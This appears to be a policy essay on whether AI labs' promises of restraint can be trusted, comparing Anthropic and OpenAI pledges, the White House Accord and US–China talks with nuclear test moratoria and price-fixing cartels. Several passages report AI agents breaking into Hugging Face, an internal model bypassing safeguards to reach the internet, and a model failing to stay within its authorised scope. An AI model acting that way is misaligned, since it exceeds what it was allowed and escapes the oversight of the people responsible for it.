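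Conditional restraint lasts only while the rival also holds back. In August 1958 Eisenhower offered to stop nuclear tests for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union stopped too. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November, then stopped without a signed agreement. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, but he promised to give notice first and never resumed. France, which had promised nothing, began testing in February 1960. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September. It exploded dozens more that autumn, including the largest ever, at about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the first Soviet explosion.

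A test series on that scale takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union had evidently been preparing during the moratorium. These preparations didn't break the moratorium, which covered only explosions. A lab could similarly prepare during a pause in training by collecting data and writing code to use when the pause ended.

The nuclear withdrawals of 1991 came closest to agreed restraint, although the American and Soviet governments made matching announcements rather than signing a treaty. On 27 September George H. W. Bush telephoned Mikhail Gorbachev, then announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take others off its ships. Gorbachev replied with similar cuts on 5 October, and Boris Yeltsin extended them in January 1992. The two sides removed thousands of warheads from army units and ships without inspections. American officials have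 complained since 2004 that Russia never completed its cuts, but neither government has formally cancelled its promise. Both had their own reasons to act, because the Soviet Union was falling apart and its short-range warheads were scattered across several republics.

The promises that lasted covered weapons their owners were fairly glad to give up. Both sides wanted to go on testing nuclear weapons, and their moratorium on tests lasted less than three years. A lab also wants to build its next model, so a promise to hold off is more like the test moratorium than like the promises that lasted.

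### What the labs promised before November

Anthropic made an early promise of unilateral restraint in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted AI models into safety levels by how dangerous they might be, and the company committed to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind. Other labs published similar policies.

Anthropic weakened its promise in stages. It had also said it would define the fourth safety level, including tests to warn that a model was approaching it, before any model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025 without having published those tests. Anthropic replied that a revision in October 2024 had replaced the old rule. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy and dropped the pause pledge. Under the new version,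 Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leading labs are usually close together, so the exception applies when a rival would most want to rely on the promise.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI*, makes a respectable case for changing such policies often, comparing them to the rough first version of a product. He argues that nobody yet knows which safeguards work, so a company should publish an imperfect commitment, find its faults and revise it. That is sensible advice for a company managing its own risks, but it is much less useful to a rival that has to decide today whether to hold back based on a commitment that may change next year.

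Anthropic next said, in its June essay, that it would expect to pause if its rivals verifiably did. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blogger who works with coding agents recalls calling this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one rival would always refuse.

Anthropic's chief executive has since made the pledge look even weaker. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed this. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, presumes that the remark about authoritarian states concerns a pause that China does not join, and asks Amodei whether he would want one that included everybody. The question matters because Amodei's other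 two reasons would still apply if China joined.

OpenAI's main written commitment, its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly. Arms control treaties also allow withdrawal. A party can leave the 1963 test ban treaty if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must give three months' notice. OpenAI's framework sets no notice period, so its rivals might learn of a change only when it took effect.

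OpenAI did stop some of its work in the summer of 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it suspended part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after an internal model bypassed safeguards to reach the internet. The company also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that a security drive had paused a quarter of the company's production engineering projects.

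These pauses are better evidence than any policy document that a lab can stop alone and survive, but they are weak evidence that a lab would stop to honor an agreement. OpenAI was repairing its own faulty systems after public embarrassment. It had promised its rivals nothing and could restart whenever it chose.

### The September plan

The plan Amodei published on 12 September has three steps, each involving a different kind of restraint. First, Anthropic would admit outside evaluators regardless of what anyone else did. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. The steps need not come in strict order, and Anthropic committed only to the first.

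Amodei says he saw little point in a slowdown in 2023, because models then were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks an extra year or two would let researchers make AI much safer. He also worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet. But nothing Anthropic promised in September would have delayed its own models at all.

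Altman agreed within days that the industry needed to pace the frontier. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports a longer statement in which he insisted that pacing does not mean stopping. He said that labs need not wait for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law. He added that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work will be safe, before any major reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) that it expects to make a model much more capable.

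Those who agreed on a slowdown did not necessarily agree on how slow to go. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who signed the employees' statement in July, as wanting a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Others who signed would hardly call that slowing down. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had continued to release advanced models despite their calls for restraint.

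### Six weeks, 14 days and 90 days

Anthropic made its promises more specific on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, when Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if the safety work is not good enough by January. The company had also held back full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused general release of new ones.

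Anthropic has spent the time largely on security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety projects, after moving dozens earlier. It has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security faults in its internal systems.

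Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei wants a law that would impose a longer wait on every frontier lab, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, with an agency able to extend it. The law would also require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block models it judged too dangerous.

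The case for waiting rests on how fast AI is now helping to build AI. METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks (range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed around 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

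Waiting to use a new model slows a lab's research only slightly when people still do much of the work. If the new model would make research 20 per cent faster, a lab that continued at the old speed during a 14-day wait would lose about two and a third days of progress. It would lose 15 days during a 90-day wait.

The wait matters much more if AI systems begin to build their successors by themselves. If a model could produce the next one in ten days, a lab with no wait could go through 36 generations in a year. A 14-day wait would stretch each generation to 24 days and limit the lab to 15 a year, and a 90-day wait would limit it to three. Even the 14-day wait would cut the number of generations by more than half, while barely affecting the way labs work today. This makes it a reasonable speed limit, as long as the lab still keeps to it when the process starts to run away.

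### OpenAI's proposal on the same day

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published their own, on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes their argument that something "vastly beyond our understanding" may be beyond human control even if its aims perfectly match those of the people it serves. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) adds that they asked other leading developers to make the same commitment.

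One practical proposal is a series of capability thresholds. A lab would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before crossing each one, and the criteria for the first would concern whether people can still monitor what a model does. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. In The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI says it wants shared standards because its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and it didn't know whether other labs were being as careful.

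OpenAI would judge capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If a model gives each correct piece a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. A perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better. OpenAI has promised to publish its scores over time, although doing so could help competitors.

Perplexity scores are hard to compare between labs. If two models predict a text equally well, but the second splits it into pieces twice as long, the first might score 8 and the second 64, because each of the second model's predictions covers two of the first's. Labs could correct for this by measuring per letter, but they would also have to agree on a text that none of them had trained on. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who proposed the idea on 22 November, acknowledged the difficulty of comparison. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI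 propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, he also admitted that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A lab could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its model became much better at solving problems.

Diario TI also notes that OpenAI's essay does not specify where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that ignored the limit. Amodei would settle those questions by law, while Altman and Brockman would leave them to an agreement between labs. Amodei nevertheless welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure, which any agreement would need.

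### The White House Accord

The best-known American labs have also made joint promises, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September. The six lead or represent Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

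Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the one-page text at length. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor, and put an independent committee of its board in charge. The signatories accept that it may make sense to make these steps law later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they did not choose a common auditor or a single testing method.

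A company could meet every term of the Accord while training models as fast as its chips allowed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord does commit the companies to controls and audits that would help verify a restraint commitment if the same companies ever made one.

The signatories set deadlines on 3 December, when they met members of the administration's AI task force. CNA (2026) reports that by 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, but said only that they "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance by that date. A journalist can check whether Meta has hired an auditor by 31 December,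 but it will take longer to find out whether the auditor is any good.

### Four questions for a promise

A lab deciding whether to rely on a rival's promise of restraint would want to know exactly what the promise covers, whether outsiders can check that the rival is keeping it, what the rival gives up by keeping it, and who can withdraw it.

| Commitment | How specific is it? | Can outsiders see it kept? | What does it cost? | Who may cancel it? |
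|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's June statement on a joint pause** | No length or trigger | Nothing to see until rivals pause | Nothing so far | Anthropic |
| **OpenAI's September pause** | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, with no end date | Only through OpenAI's statements | A real competitive cost, by OpenAI's account | OpenAI |
| **Anthropic's training delay** | At least six weeks, to January | Only through Anthropic's statements | At most, about half of a three-month lead | Anthropic |
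| **Anthropic's 14-day wait** | A fixed period, with safety research exempt | Embedded evaluators might, but nobody has the task | Probably a few days of research per model | Anthropic |
| **OpenAI's proposed thresholds** | No figures yet | Published scores that outsiders can't verify | Some competitive information | OpenAI |
| **White House Accord** | Dated tasks, but no common test | Appointments yes, quality of controls no | Staff and audit fees | Each signatory |

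The last column hardly varies. Eisenhower and Khrushchev could also cancel their moratorium at will, so a right to cancel does not make a promise worthless. But each had a fair chance of noticing a large test by the other within days, whereas a lab that resumed training early could keep it secret for months.

Anthropic's stock market listing gives outsiders one check that the superpowers never had. In its prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new base model "for more than a month". A company that lies in a prospectus can face lawsuits and prosecution, so even the blogger at Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. But outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see the training start.

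It is also hard to judge how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. That would be true if the whole company had stood still, but Anthropic could go on improving and selling the models it had, and it released two new ones on 9 November. By Amodei's account, Anthropic gave up more earlier in the year, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months. He disclosed that in October, long after a rival could have responded.

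Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of 30 November, but an index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. The rise is therefore weak evidence of what the delay will cost.

### Too small to matter?

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait almost too feeble to describe. He assumes that an unstoppable system is six Claude generations away and that all progress halts during each wait, which gains humanity 6 × 14 = 84 days. These assumptions are generous, as he admits. If the lab keeps working with its old model during each wait, and each new model speeds up its work by 20 per cent, the six waits gain about two weeks.

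Häggström argues that the labs should stop outright, whatever their rivals do, because a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay the disaster. The argument is strong if one lab could delay the disaster by stopping alone. If OpenAI would reach the same point a few months after Anthropic stopped, Anthropic would have gained those months but lost its influence over what followed. Häggström could reply that such a dramatic act would change what governments and the public were willing to do. Neither side can show what the reaction would be, and much of the disagreement depends on that.

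Tech Trenches takes the problem of observation further. The 14-day rule depends on distinguishing capabilities research from safety research, and Anthropic makes that distinction itself. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge it, but he names nobody who will check which jobs used the new model. The blogger also doubts that the company's public position is its real one. In October Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, under which only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model. The department would have had to convince a federal judge that a disaster was imminent and would cost over a billion dollars or cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Six weeks later Amodei was asking for an agency with much broader powers. He may have changed his mind, or the draft bill may be what the company would settle for. The blogger adds that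 a large, newly listed company can afford such rules more easily than a lab trying to catch up.

### Can a small step start a larger one?

Supporters of first steps can answer that the size of the step matters less than what follows it. In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood worked out a method for building on a first step. A government announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule where its enemy can see, and asks for something in return. If the enemy reciprocates, the government offers more. The exchange between Bush and Gorbachev went roughly this way, although Bush's opening concession was large.

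The step has to persuade a rival that the lab means it, and a large sacrifice alone won't do that, because a bluffing lab may be willing to give up more than an honest one. In the two-lab game, a lab that believes racing carries a 50 per cent chance of disaster expects a payoff of 1 if both labs race and 6 if both hold back, so it would give up as much as 5 to persuade its rival to stop. A lab that puts the chance at 10 per cent and plans to race as soon as its rival stops expects 1.8 if both race and 9 if it races alone, so it would give up as much as 7.2.

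A convincing step therefore has to hurt a lab that is bluffing more than an honest one. Giving up training time comes close, because a lab that hopes for a joint slowdown expects to give up that time anyway, while a lab that plans to race needs it. Spending on security is less convincing, because a lab that intended to win outright would be especially keen to protect its models from theft. Anthropic's delay combines lost training time with security spending, so a suspicious rival could read it as a sign of either restraint or an intent to win.

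The labs copy one another. Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always became more interested in that practice. Rivals followed Anthropic's scaling policy in 2023, and OpenAI promised to match its embedded evaluators within days, though neither company has given evaluators everything "employee-like" suggested. Copying can also spread weaker rules. By 2025 three labs had reserved the right to relax their safeguards if others did, and in 2026 the company that had first promised to pause withdrew that promise.

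Gorbachev could answer Bush within eight days because Bush had named types of weapon that the Soviet Union also had. OpenAI has nothing so definite to match in Anthropic's training delay, because both companies keep their schedules private and OpenAI had already paused for its own reasons. OpenAI could more easily copy the 14-day wait, and both companies could let METR, which already works with them, read the records of which research jobs used a new model. OpenAI would have to widen METR's access, but it would probably lose only a few days of research per model, so it could hardly refuse the wait as too burdensome.

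## What happens when a lab breaks the agreement or never joins?

OpenAI and Anthropic will still be competing next month, so a lab that cheats now can lose its rival's cooperation later. The one-off payoff tables leave out this reason to keep promises. Suppose both labs agree to hold back, and each plans to do so until it catches the other racing, then race too. R is what a lab gets each month while both hold back, T is what it gets while it cheats undetected, and P is what it gets while both race. In the first of the earlier tables, R was 6, T was 10 and P was 2.

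Let d be the weight a lab gives to next month relative to this one, so that at d = 0.9 a payoff of 10 next month counts as 9 today. If the rival takes k months to notice, a cheat gets T for k months and P from then on, while an honest lab gets R throughout. When we add up the discounted payoffs, honesty is at least as good as cheating if

R ≥ T(1 − dᵏ) + P × dᵏ,

which rearranges to

dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

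With these numbers, the right side is 4/8, or 0.5. At d = 0.9, dᵏ is 0.53 after six months and 0.48 after seven, so the agreement holds if the rival detects cheating within six months. At d = 0.8, the rival must detect it within three months.

Ordinary impatience would not push d that low. A company that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year has a monthly d of about 0.992, so the threat would deter it even if its rival took seven years to notice. But d also reflects the chance that the rivalry ends because a lab runs out of money, gets bought or wins. A 10 per cent chance of that each month lowers d to about 0.89 and brings the limit back to six months.

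Recursive self-improvement could lower d by bringing the end of the race closer, and raise T by making each month of secret work more valuable. The table gives the longest detection time, in whole months, at which restraint still holds.

| Monthly payoff from cheating (T) | Lowest acceptable dᵏ | d = 0.99 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 68 | 6 | 3 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 25 | 2 | 1 |
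| 50 | 0.92 | 8 | None | None |

In the cells marked "None", the agreement fails even if the rival notices within a month.

Negotiators can also try to raise R. Fist and colleagues suggest that if pacing becomes necessary, labs should have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. If that raised R from 6 to 8, the rival would have 13 months to detect cheating at d = 0.9. A fixed end date has the opposite effect. If everyone knows a pause will end on 31 January, a lab has no future cooperation to lose in the last month, so it may resume early, and a rival that expects this may resume even earlier.

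### Breakout time

The formula applies only if the rival can always retaliate. If a few months of cheating gave a lab a permanent, decisive lead, it would never reach the months in which it gets only P. At d = 0.9, the value today of permanent restraint is 60, while the value today of a win worth 1,000 after six months of cheating is about 530. No threat of later retaliation would deter that lab, so the other labs would have to stop it before it won.

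Diplomats measure a similar danger in nuclear programmes by breakout time, usually the time a government needs to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. The Obama administration estimated that the 2015 nuclear deal lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year, which would give other governments more time to notice a breach, argue about it and respond. For labs, breakout time is the time a defector needs to turn a breach into a decisive advantage.

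Suppose a lab secretly starts the 29-day training run described earlier, on 100,000 chips. A monitor reads the logs after 30 days and takes two weeks to investigate, and the other labs take two more weeks to agree on a response. By then the cheating lab has had its new model for 29 days. The others need at least another 29 days to train their own, so the cheating lab stays ahead for about two months. The leading labs are often a few months apart anyway, so this lead is probably not decisive now. But if each model could build its successor in ten days, the cheating lab could produce five more generations in those two months.

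The other labs could respond faster if they kept a training run of their own ready to start. Kennedy made a similar commitment to win the Senate's approval for the 1963 test ban, promising to keep the United States ready to resume tests in the atmosphere. Readiness reduces what a lab can gain by cheating, but it also shortens the ready lab's own breakout time, and a nervous rival may take it for preparation to cheat.

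### Seventeen years undetected

The worst known breach of an arms agreement shows how large k can be. By 1974, two years after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug organisation that developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In 1980, American officials asked publicly about the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk but could not prove its cause, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation that bad meat was to blame plausible.

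The secret came out when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris in October 1989. He described a programme far larger than Western intelligence had imagined. British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991, where their hosts evaded many questions. Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in April 1992, about 20 years after the signing. That autumn Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, left for the United States and supplied much more detail. A later agreement on mutual visits collapsed before outsiders saw Russia's military laboratories, and American officials still accuse Russia of keeping an offensive programme.

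Seventeen years passed between the signing and Pasechnik's defection. Even at d = 0.99, dᵏ would be about 0.13 after that long, far below the 0.5 needed in the example. The convention had no inspectors, so this is evidence about unverified promises and only weak evidence about how well inspections work.

Retaliation was also slow and mild. Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush raised the matter with Gorbachev privately, partly because they did not want to weaken him or endanger other treaties. Breaches that satellites could see took years to resolve too. American satellites spotted a forbidden radar station near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted only in 1989 that the station broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile banned by the INF Treaty, but did not leave the treaty until 2019. In practice,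 k has to include the time to respond to a breach, which may be longer than the time to detect it.

A lab would find it harder to keep a secret for 17 years, because its engineers can resign and join a rival. But until press reports in 2024 forced a change, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company. Fist and colleagues want Congress to protect whistleblowers who report on automated AI research. That would help, but a secret training run needs far fewer people than Biopreparat did, and a lab that had handed most of its research to AI agents would have even fewer who could report it.

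### Why price-fixing cartels break up

Price-fixing cartels are agreements between companies, so they may be a better guide to labs than treaties are. Each member gains by quietly undercutting the agreed price, and the others can't sue because the agreement is usually illegal.

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), a review by the economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow, found that cartels lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within a year and some survived for decades. Cheating ended some, but new competitors and members' failure to adjust their agreement when conditions changed were larger problems. The average covers only discovered cartels, so the true figure could be quite different. Still, the evidence suggests that rival companies can often keep an agreement that no court will enforce. Labs may find this harder than most companies do, since few industries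 change as quickly as AI.

Some cartels dealt with cheating by having the cheats compensate the other members. In the early 1990s the makers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, reported their sales every month and agreed that any company that exceeded its share would buy from those that had fallen short. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), a study of 81 international cartels, Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels with a compensation scheme were less likely to fall apart, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. This may be partly because cartels already in trouble retaliate more. Even so, the finding suggests that an agreement held together only by the threat of a renewed race may be fragile. Labs could instead agree that any lab that used more computing than its allowance in one quarter would give the excess to the others in the next.

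Permanent retaliation also means that a false alarm can end cooperation for good. In the 1880s the railways that carried grain east from Chicago ran a cartel, and a member that lost traffic could not be sure whether a rival had undercut it or demand had fallen. The economist Robert Porter found in *A Study of Cartel Stability* (1983) that the railways fell into several price wars between 1880 and 1886 and returned to cooperation after each. On the usual interpretation, a temporary price war was costly enough to discourage cheating but didn't destroy the cartel whenever someone made a mistake. Labs would face the same doubt if logs couldn't clearly distinguish research from customer service.

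The vitamin C cartel may be the one most like the labs' situation. European and Japanese manufacturers fixed prices from 1991, but the cartel broke down in 1995 because Chinese producers, who had not joined, were taking their customers.

### What can the other labs do to a cheat?

Resuming the race is the only punishment a lab can impose by itself, but it harms the punisher as well as the cheat, and it endangers everyone else if racing could end in disaster. Once the breach is public, both labs would gain by returning to restraint, so a cheat may expect its rival to forgive it. A smaller penalty would be more credible. For example, the other labs might train for as long as the cheat had and then return to the agreement.

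Exposure could lead a lab's staff to leave. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he was back within five days. Employees can therefore overrule a board, but in this case they did so to restore a chief executive. The company carried on after the two leaders of its team on controlling superintelligent AI resigned in May 2024, even though one of them complained that safety had taken second place to products.

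The threat of losing customers is weaker, since a lab that cheats successfully will have the better model. Some hospitals, banks and governments might leave a supplier that broke a public safety commitment, but others would probably want to try its new model.

Chip and cloud suppliers could do much more damage. In April 2018, the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying the Chinese telecoms manufacturer ZTE because it had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. Within a month, ZTE announced that it had stopped its main operations. The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE had paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replaced its board.

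American labs face government pressure too. Dodge and Hochberg recount that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, in vague terms, to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and that Anthropic then withdrew the Mythos and Fable models from public release. This happened without any agreement between labs, so a government that wanted to enforce one would already have some means of pressuring them.

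Suppose losing its suppliers reduced a cheating lab's payoff from 2 a month to 0. The lowest acceptable dᵏ would fall from 0.5 to 0.4, and at d = 0.9 the agreement could tolerate cheating that went undetected for eight months instead of six. But the sanction would hurt some labs much more than others. A cloud company can shut off rented computers at once, but chips that a lab already owns keep working. Google designs its own AI chips. It also sells computing to Anthropic and has invested in it, so in judging Anthropic it would be judging a customer, a competitor and its own investment. Other suppliers would lose sales by refusing to serve a lab, and probably wouldn't do so unless a contract or law required it. Antitrust law would determine whether labs could lawfully organise a collective refusal.

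### Labs that never join

An agreement between American labs would leave out DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and other Chinese companies. It would also do little to control open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained files for anyone to download and run. Developers can't recall those files if a model turns out to be dangerous.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. These figures are hard to reconcile because many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, which suggests how uncertain such measurements are. Both estimates are based mainly on published tests, which a trailing lab can prepare for, and they predate the strongest models of 2026.

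If an outsider is seven months behind and keeps up its usual pace, a six-week pause cuts the gap to about five and a half months, and a seven-month pause closes it. By this simple estimate, only a long pause could give an outsider the lead. But followers get part of their speed from the leaders. Dodge and Hochberg think DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model on the outputs of Western models. Such copying can bring a follower close to the frontier but helps much less in passing it. If the leaders stopped releasing better models, the followers would eventually have nothing better to copy, so they would probably slow down as they caught up.

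The Substack essay *America First* asks whether the United States could pace AI alone. It calls America the only country able to produce a frontier model and questions the fear that China would overtake it. America may be the only such country now, but relying on that becomes riskier with every month of a pause, since Chinese engineers can also find new methods. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Chinese researchers have been very inventive with far less computing power than their American counterparts.

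Washington tries to maintain the gap by restricting chips. In TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China's own chips are probably many years behind, though he has an interest in saying so. The best chip Chinese buyers can get under licence is Nvidia's H200, and they have ordered few. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department also acted against Chinese companies that use advanced chips in other countries' data centres. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

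Fist and colleagues want to extend the American lead over China because it would give more time to manage the risks and strengthen Washington's position in negotiations. A longer lead would make a temporary American slowdown less risky. But extending the lead might convince Beijing that talk of safety is part of an effort to hold China back, which would make an agreement that includes Chinese labs harder to reach.

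### The case for and against a deal with China

Supporters of a deal start from the danger both countries share. An essay in Lawfare argues that in a race for military dominance, each country risks coming second, which could mean annihilation in a war. It proposes a joint laboratory instead. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that AI control needs time more than chips, energy or capital, and that the two governments can gain some of that time by working together.

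Dodge and Hochberg fear that China would cheat on an AI arms control agreement. They also argue that China favours arms control because it is behind and gains if everyone else slows down. They add that Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, which shared civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s, sometimes ended up helping countries build weapons.

China would gain an advantage mainly if it could cheat undetected. If inspectors could confirm that Chinese labs had stopped, equal restraint would keep China in second place, which gives Beijing a reason to refuse. Choussat and Khoja think inspectors inside labs and data centres would make a secret training run about as hard to hide as an aeroplane taking off past a control tower. That is persuasive for sites with inspectors, but an undeclared data centre, the equivalent of Biopreparat, would have none. Finding one in China would depend on chip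 records and spies.

Dodge and Hochberg argue that China would cheat, citing its conduct under trade agreements and German and Soviet breaches of arms treaties. These precedents are a fair reason for suspicion, but they don't show that China would break this particular agreement. A government that feared losing control of AI would have its own reason to comply.

The Chinese government could probably make its companies comply if it wanted to. The Carnegie Endowment describes China's AI rules, which include mandatory registration and testing of models, as the most extensive and detailed in the world, and says they have not dramatically slowed innovation. In an older example, Chinese vitamin C producers limited their exports and fixed prices, and when American buyers sued, China's commerce ministry told the court that Chinese law had required it. A deal with China might therefore need the consent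 of one government instead of a dozen companies, although that government could also organise the cheating.

Smaller forms of cooperation carry less risk. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) compares areas of safety research by how far joint work could spread dangerous capabilities, leak sensitive information or create openings for harm. It identifies verification methods and shared protocols as suitable areas. A larger agreement would need both, so rivals could develop them before deciding whether to make one.

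### The talks so far

American and Chinese officials held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023 in Woodside, California. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that a follow-up in Switzerland in 2024 went badly because the Chinese delegates dismissed runaway AI as an academic worry and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "being a trap". Dodge and Hochberg think China is the one setting a trap. The two governments still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

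The US and China resumed talks on AI in 2026 after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. Chinese state media outlet Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first meeting took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent chaired it, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. This arrangement gives the talks senior sponsors and a regular timetable, but also puts them alongside the chip dispute that overwhelmed the 2024 meeting.

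After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", the name Trump prefers, where the Chinese one uses "AI". In a speech on 10 November, quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

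Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip restrictions. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent later told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. VOA also quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology at the same summit, which makes an early agreement on pacing look unlikely.

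UDN gave 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed it as due that month. By 3 December neither government appeared to have announced a result. That day The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi were days away from their fourth meeting of the year.

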